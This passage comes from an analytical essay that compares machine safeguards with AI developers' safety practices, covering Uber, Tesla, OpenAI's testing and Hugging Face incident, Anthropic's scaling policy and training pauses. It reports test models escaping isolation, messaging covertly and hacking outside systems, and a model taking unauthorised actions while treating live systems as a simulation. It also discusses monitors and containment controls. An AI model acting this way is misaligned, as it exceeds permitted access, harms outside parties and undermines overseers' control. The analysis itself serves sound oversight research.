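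Uber may have added the one-second delay partly for safety, because a car that brakes hard for a false alarm can be hit from behind. Of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars in the previous 18 months, 25 were rear-end collisions caused by other vehicles. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

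The three decisions were more dangerous together than separately. Uber relied on the operator to make up for the missing braking, and then halved the number of people in the car. Rasmussen described a similar pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Uber also had reason to doubt the operators, its last protection. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones and fired nine. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at the video of this operator.

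Uber got little warning from its experience on the road. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and in 18 months of self-driving tests they had struck something only twice, a bent post and a parked car. Similarly, a machinist who works with a disabled door switch sees few accidents and so gets little warning of the danger.

### Attention checks in Tesla cars

Tesla sells cars that steer, accelerate and brake themselves but still need a driver who watches the road. Autopilot is the basic system, and Full Self-Driving is a more capable one that costs extra. To keep drivers attentive, the car checks on them and issues warnings, which owners call "nags". This check has much the same purpose as an interlock.

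Owners and Tesla have both weakened Autopilot's check that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. When Autopilot came out in 2015, the car waited about three minutes before warning a driver whose hands seemed to be off the wheel. Tesla later cut this to 30 seconds, but Quartz reported in 2023 that the interval kept changing with software updates. Consumer Reports found the check easy to bypass, and AgriNews (2023) noted that some drivers had found it easy to fool.

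The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in 2021. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) describes how the agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because Autopilot was off or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

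These figures don't show how many of the drivers had tricked the check. A driver can satisfy a weak check by keeping a hand on the wheel without looking at the road. NHTSA mainly blamed the design, which combined a system that encouraged drivers to trust it with checks too weak to keep them engaged. The German accident insurers judge factory machines in much the same way.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, for a software update that added more prominent alerts and additional checks. Tesla accepted in its recall filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although AgriNews reports that the company disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. Four months later NHTSA began to examine whether the update worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 further crashes of the same types and says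 that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could readily reverse that part.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, have received the update. But this figure includes every car with the new software, so a car is still counted as protected if its driver has reversed the optional part of the update.

Tesla, by contrast, was letting drivers pay less attention while using Full Self-Driving. NHTSA objected to several of the company's public messages because they encouraged drivers to rely on the system too much, including an August 2025 statement that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention". In December 2025 a Tesla owner noticed that the car now let drivers look at their phones for long periods. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed that they could text while driving, depending on the surrounding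 traffic. InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving* notes that nearly every state bans texting at the wheel and that Musk's condition is unclear. Fortune (2025) found that the Model Y owner's manual still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the government to act on drivers sleeping in Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that his letter cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, including 17 from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, had tested the driver-monitoring checks in conditions where the car has more trouble seeing the driver. If the people in the videos really were asleep, the videos prove that a driver can sleep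 without the car stopping. They can't show how often this happens, because most drivers who fall asleep don't appear on social media.

NHTSA had two larger investigations open by then. One, from October 2025, covered 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations under Full Self-Driving. The other, which the agency escalated in March 2026, covered 3.2 million cars and the system's performance in poor visibility. Both concern how the car drives, but their outcome will affect how much harm a weak check on the driver's attention can do, because a car that makes mistakes needs an attentive driver.

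Owners have a clear motive for defeating the check, since the driver gets the free time while other people on the road share the danger. Tesla's motive for relaxing it is poorly documented. Customers complained about the nags and cheered the change in December 2025, so commercial pressure is a reasonable guess. The company may also believe that its software has improved enough to need less supervision. Tesla did not answer Fortune's questions about the change. It could compare crash rates for similar journeys before and after the update, which would show whether less supervision was justified, though not why the company chose it.

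### Allegations against OpenAI

Outsiders could examine the changes Uber and Tesla made, but the evidence about OpenAI's commercial products comes mostly from unnamed insiders and people suing the company.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), says they described the tests as less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing risks. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while o3, a reasoning model, had days. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted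 to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

OpenAI disputed the implication. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, replied that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. His reply is consistent with testing having become faster. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, said it had "relatively little time" with o3, less than with the earlier o1.

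Testing time therefore probably fell, at least for some testers. It is harder to say whether protection fell too. Automated tests can do in a day what took people weeks, and a company that has tested several similar models knows better where to look. But a newer model may have dangerous abilities that take time to find. OpenAI would have to publish which tests it ran on each model, how long they took and which ones it dropped to settle the question. The claim about competition is based on what unnamed sources believed about the company's reasons.

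A lawsuit makes a similar claim about an earlier model. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible. They also allege that OpenAI could have detected and ended dangerous conversations but did not. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems identified 377 of the messages as self-harm content. If that is right, the detector worked but was not set up to end the conversations, like a gate switch on a robot cell that records each opening without stopping the robot.

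Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, expanded their allegations in October 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), against OpenAI, Altman, and unnamed employees and investors, alleges that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm through its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The family's lawyers say the rules once required ChatGPT to refuse such conversations outright, and that OpenAI first changed this in May 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched. A later revision, two months before Adam's death, removed suicide and self-harm from a list in the Model Spec, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* summarises the alleged change as one from refusing to comforting and engaging.

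OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, so anyone can compare its versions, but the comparison doesn't show why the company revised it. A company might tell its model to stay in a conversation with someone in crisis because a flat refusal can leave that person with nobody to talk to. It might also do so because people use a product more when it keeps talking. Only internal documents or testimony could show which motive OpenAI had.

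The amended complaint replaced a claim of reckless indifference with one of intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. According to TIME (2025), the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. The prospect of higher damages gives the lawyers a reason to allege intent, so the allegation alone is weak evidence that OpenAI acted intentionally.

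OpenAI would not discuss the details of the amended complaint with reporters, but said that it continuously refines its systems to protect users. In a court filing that November, it called the death a tragedy that ChatGPT did not cause, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. That doesn't contradict the claim about weaker rules, because ChatGPT could have recommended help many times and still continued conversations that the older rules would have ended. Soon after the first complaint, OpenAI had also promised to strengthen its safeguards for long conversations and for users in crisis.

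State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and Altman, begins by rejecting a statement on OpenAI's web page for parents. Eight more state attorneys general sued in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry. These suits are mainly about what OpenAI told the public. A company can mislead customers about a safeguard that it never had, so even if the states win, they may not establish that OpenAI removed one. By December 2026, the states' suits were only months old, and the Raines' account of OpenAI's motives was still an allegation.

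### Tests with safeguards lowered on purpose

OpenAI has documented one case in which it ran models without their usual protections. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could attack software. OpenAI had meant each model to work alone in an isolated environment without open internet access. The models escaped, exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorised, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

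Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

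OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse. It said on the first day that it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability. Few motives in this field are so well documented, and the reason is a good one, because testing a model that refuses every attack can't show how dangerous it would be if someone got past the refusals.

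Machine builders face the same problem when they commission a machine. A technician may need to watch a part move with the guard open, and about a fifth of the German safety experts had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards, mostly during this kind of work. As with setting up a machine, defeating a safeguard can be reasonable if other precautions protect people. By this standard, it was reasonable for OpenAI to turn off the classifiers if it contained and monitored the models more closely than usual.

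OpenAI monitored these tests less closely than much of its other work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company ran its monitors of models' reasoning on many of its largest training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. A monitor that only reads need not change a model's score, so the purpose of the tests can't explain why OpenAI didn't use one. OpenAI doesn't give a reason. The computing power required, an oversight or too much confidence in the isolation could each account for the gap.

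OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident. An alert also might not have been enough. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board and their forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not learn how significant this was. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had re-established their message board. A plant takes a similar risk when it clears a fault and restarts the line before anyone knows the cause.

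OpenAI also left out other protections that its customers get, including the standard instructions to the model and an automatic reviewer of the model's actions. In a test it built afterwards, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software setup. Some of these protections might have lowered the scores OpenAI was trying to measure. But the figure indicates that much of the good behaviour customers see depends on the product around the model, so a developer loses much of it when testing the model without that product.

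OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and compulsory monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training. It said its first controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and reported in August that the whole response had brought significant cost and delays.

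Those delays show that the missing protections would have slowed OpenAI down, but they don't show that OpenAI left them out for that reason. No published document shows anyone at OpenAI deciding against monitoring to save time, whereas Uber said that using one operator let it run more cars. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not released the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it told them what they were not allowed to do.

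In both cases the company was testing an unfinished system and relying on one remaining protection, an attentive operator at Uber and an isolated environment at OpenAI. Both protections failed, and people outside the company were harmed. By contrast, a technician who opens a guard during commissioning usually stands next to the machine, and so has a strong personal reason to check what other protections are in place.

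## Have AI developers kept their promises to slow down or stop?

A gate switch interrupts one job at a time, but an AI developer that keeps a promise to hold back a model until it is safe may lose months. Developers have made such promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Developers can also rewrite these frameworks themselves.

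Frameworks usually consist of if-then commitments. If a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, for example, then the developer must have certain protections in place. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

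Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, required stricter protection against misuse and theft than ASL-2. The company left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

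Anthropic reaffirmed this promise in October 2024 but extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, and it argued that the old deadline had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, and later that month it put ASL-3 into effect.

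Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. Still, all three changes made the policy easier to comply with, and Rasmussen's account of drift would predict a series of small, defensible relaxations like this. Anthropic also added new capability thresholds in the same period, so the policy was not simply getting weaker.

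The policy also led Anthropic to do expensive work. Anthropic (2026) says the ASL-3 requirement pushed it to develop its misuse classifiers, and the first version increased the computing needed to run a model by almost a quarter. Anthropic introduced these protections even though its tests could not establish whether its models had passed the threshold. But it says it met ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", so its promise to pause had not yet been seriously tested.

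### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The previous version committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

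| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 and its revisions |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate protections aren't ready | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
| Protection against known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better |
| Protection for much more capable models | Required, but mostly undefined | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic sets itself public goals |
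| Public reporting | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or that helps double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That commitment lapses if it loses its lead. If instead all the competitors at this level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

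Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless. The company would lose the most by pausing in that situation, which is also when a promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model is highly capable. The threshold has been hard to define, and the company revised it in April and July. Under the July wording, AI could be speeding up research dramatically without a model crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress from rising.

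Some of the additions make Anthropic easier to hold to account. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it has followed its own procedures. But outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. In July, Anthropic stopped sharing unredacted reports with all its regular staff and promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees.

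### Was it a broken promise?

TIME reported the February change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. The criticism is strong because a promise to stop only matters when the developer would rather continue. Competition was not a surprise either, since Anthropic had hoped from the start that its policy would influence its rivals.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable states' top-priority operations to be "currently not possible".

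The last reason resembles a machinist's complaint that a milling machine can't be set up with its door closed. But the 2023 policy already committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't build protections in time. Anthropic could have kept that promise, though it had changed its estimate of what keeping it would achieve and how much the company would lose.

In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and, it says, before reaching the levels where the problem would arise. It had always said it would revise the policy, and there is no known case in which the old version required a pause and Anthropic refused. Changing a promise before it applies is better than secretly breaking it, but gives the public no more protection. Under the definition used for both machine safeguards and AI measures, rewriting a rule counts as removal if it reduces protection.

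Anthropic disputes that it reduces protection. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest precautions would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

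OpenAI had allowed for the same problem ten months earlier. Its framework sets two capability thresholds. A "High" model could make existing ways to cause severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must sufficiently reduce that risk before deploying it. A "Critical" model could create entirely new ways to cause severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards even while developing it.

In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserves the right to adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It sets four conditions:

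- OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but still lets its standards fall far if a rival's are very low. If every developer had the same clause, all their standards could fall towards those of the most careless one. The third condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, and each developer could conclude that its own small adjustment adds little to the total risk.

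OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment under the clause, so if it is following its own conditions, it has not made one. But it may rarely need to, because its leaders decide, on the advice of an internal safety group, whether safeguards reduce a risk "sufficiently". Under competitive pressure, they could accept a weaker safeguard as sufficient without invoking the clause.

### Why rivals matter

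In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure behind such clauses as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

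A team's payoff is 1 if it builds safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds safe AI. Here e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

In an invented example, firm A has a capability of 0.8, firm B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A takes full precautions, its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it lets A win safely. B therefore cuts precautions to get ahead, A cuts some in response, B cuts more, and so on.

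The cutting stops when A's safety level reaches 0.6. To win from there, B would have to go below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of less than 0.3. If B lets A win, it gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A therefore wins the race, with a 40% chance of disaster. More generally, if A leads by Δ, it can keep a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. A lead of 0.1 would bring A's safety level down to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster to 80%.

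The same payoffs can be used to test Anthropic's defence. Suppose A announces that it will take full precautions whatever anyone else does, and the others believe it.

| Capabilities (e = 0.5) | Chance of disaster if A competes | Chance of disaster if A insists on full safety |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.8, B 0.5 | 40% | 30% |
| A 0.6, B 0.5 | 80% | 10% |
| A 0.8, B 0.5, C 0.5 | 40% | 100% |

With a single rival, A's restraint makes everyone safer in both examples. B wins, but it is under less pressure to hurry and can take more care. If A has two evenly matched rivals, they compete with each other until neither takes any safety precautions once A can no longer win. Anthropic's argument is therefore plausible if several close competitors would keep racing after a careful developer held back, but weak if the developer's only serious rival would use the extra time to be careful too.

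The current AI industry looks more like the example with three firms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That supports Anthropic's defence, but the 100% figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on the assumption that rivals would rather accept certain disaster than let each other win.

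The model also leaves out much that could restrain a real company. It has no customers, employees, courts or regulators, and teams can't make binding agreements. It includes only one race, so nobody can learn from a near miss. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, whereas some safety training has made AI systems more useful. Only the winner's safety matters in the model, but several real companies release powerful AI systems, and any of them could cause harm.

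Amodei believes that competition can also push companies toward responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own hiring experience. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention such practices, even if the practices didn't affect their decision. Even if the effect is real, it should be strongest for practices that rivals can copy easily, and a long pause is hard to copy.

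Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This doesn't mean secrecy about safety would help. In the example, B is careful only because it believes A's announcement. If B could not check that A was holding back, it would have to race as before.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic's pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

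The companies pointed to the incidents to explain their pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic found that its model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of a letter about slowing AI development that employees of several companies published on 28 July. The letter may have made pausing easier to defend, but the incidents are enough to explain both pauses.

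The companies used the time to add controls. Anthropic built a system that blocks what looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so they had strong reasons to avoid falling behind and to reassure investors.

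OpenAI described its response as costly, but it is hard to tell how much each company gave up by pausing, because both paused only some of their training. The companies asked METR to review the incidents, but explaining an incident does not verify that training has stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

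It is also unclear whether OpenAI was keeping a promise. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have shown Critical capability, the level at which OpenAI has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July. If a company pauses because its leaders are alarmed rather than because its policy requires it, another pause is harder to count on.

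The summer's pauses are consistent with the argument from machine safeguards, which concerns harm that is rare, delayed or falls on others. In July the harm had just happened, and both companies had to explain it in public. A plant that repairs its interlocks after an injury has done the right thing, but the repair doesn't show whether it would have maintained them without the injury.

Government requirements forced some of the interruptions that summer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the US government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases are evidence of what a government can enforce, but they don't show what developers will do voluntarily.

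### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

The letter's main concern is AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a specified level of capability.

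The letter, signed a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, did not require any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. Anyone can check who signed, but the letter includes no verifiable action by a company.

The signatories' statement is still useful evidence about motives. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. The signatories work at these companies, and some run them. Their explanation also suits their employers, since it excuses each company from slowing down until a government acts. But people who wanted only an excuse would have had little reason to ask for rules that could bind them.

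### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay its own pretraining from November to January. He attributed the decision to a "higher standard of safety" and not to any particular incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as willing to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

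This pause is better evidence against the argument from machines than the summer pauses, because no accident immediately preceded it and Anthropic's own policy did not clearly require it. But critics were also putting pressure on the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day trading began.

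Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American companies are close to one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that smaller-scale research continues, though, and that Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic also held back the general release of new models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, and limited the internal use of one model until it had tested it further.

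METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If the company made no progress for six weeks and kept up that pace for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would still advance as far as it would have in 92 weeks at the old pace. So the delay may be a real sacrifice for a company in a close race and still leave AI developing much faster than before.

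Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Weekend rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption may also have moved the price, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay did no harm to the business. But a fall would have been more likely if a slower schedule had looked like a serious threat.

Anthropic is holding itself to a weaker rule than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days. A company that expects its competitors not to wait has an obvious reason to choose the shorter period. The gap shows roughly how much longer Anthropic thinks it could wait if everyone had to follow the same rule.

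Outsiders can't easily confirm when a company starts pretraining, because they have no access to the computers it runs on. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who are supposed to have access like an employee's. They may be able to check, but they may not be free to publish all their evidence. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to disclose that this had happened.

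Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. The delay counts as such a sacrifice if Anthropic keeps to it, but in early December it was only days old and the company could still shorten it.

### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the US defence department, an Anthropic customer, insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to control such weapons.

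The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts that spring but able to work with other agencies. Neither ruling was final, and neither court had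 to decide whether the limits were wise.

In this case Anthropic kept a restriction at a high and visible financial cost, and without a recent accident to answer for. The public can check the refusal and its consequences in court filings, but not how the military used Claude, since much of that use was on classified systems. Keeping the limits also earned Anthropic some goodwill with employees and customers who shared its objections, so its net loss was probably smaller than the value of the contract.

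Anthropic refused to drop its two limits for the Pentagon in the same week that it gave up its unconditional promise to pause. It may simply have cared more about the limits. The difference in risk might also have mattered, since Anthropic could lose one large customer over the limits without slowing its research, while a pause could make it lose its place among the leading developers.

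## What has kept safeguards in place, and does AI have it?

Anthropic's leaders decided for themselves to keep the limits on military use and to drop the promise to pause. A safety measure is hard to rely on if it lasts only as long as the people running the company want it. Yet by the German experts' estimates, people leave the safeguards alone on almost three-quarters of machines, and those machines probably don't all have unusually careful managers. Some safeguards hardly get in anyone's way, and some are out of reach of the people who would gain from removing them. Inspectors enforce safety laws, and employers have to pay for injuries. AI has each of these protections only in part.

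### Safeguards that don't get in the way

In its 2020–2022 survey, DGUV asked how often people defeat each type of safeguard. The table gives the share of respondents who chose each answer.

| Type of safeguard | Frequently | Permanently | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 39.1% | 6.3% | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences and covers | 27.7% | 4.4% | 32.1% |
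| Protective devices, such as light barriers | 13.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |

A light barrier sends beams across an opening and stops the machine when a hand or body blocks one. Workers can see through it and have nothing to open or close, so they gain little by defeating it. A door slows them down whenever they reach in and may block their view. Builders also tend to put doors where people need frequent access, so the 45.4% partly reflects the work done there.

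Fixed guards usually can't be removed without tools, but more respondents reported frequent defeating of fixed guards than of light barriers. Making a safeguard less of a nuisance may therefore protect it better than making it harder to remove. However, some light barriers also test themselves electronically and are hard to bypass, which may partly explain the difference.

A light barrier can't replace every door. It doesn't hold back flying metal, and it must be far enough away for the machine to stop before a hand arrives. ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning such devices, has long used this formula:

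S = K × T + C

S is the smallest safe distance, K is the assumed speed of the hand or body, and T is the time the machine takes to stop. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the barrier detects it, and is zero if the beams are close enough together. In that case, if the machine stops in 0.2 seconds and a hand moves at 2,000 millimetres a second, the barrier must be 40 centimetres from the danger. If the machine takes a full second to stop, the distance is 1.6 metres, even at the lower speed of 1,600 millimetres a second that the standard uses for longer distances. Nobody can feed parts by hand from that distance, so the builder will probably fit a door instead.

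A check on an AI agent also has to happen before the damage is done. Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they run, but OpenAI's review of finished sessions can flag a deleted database only after the data is gone.

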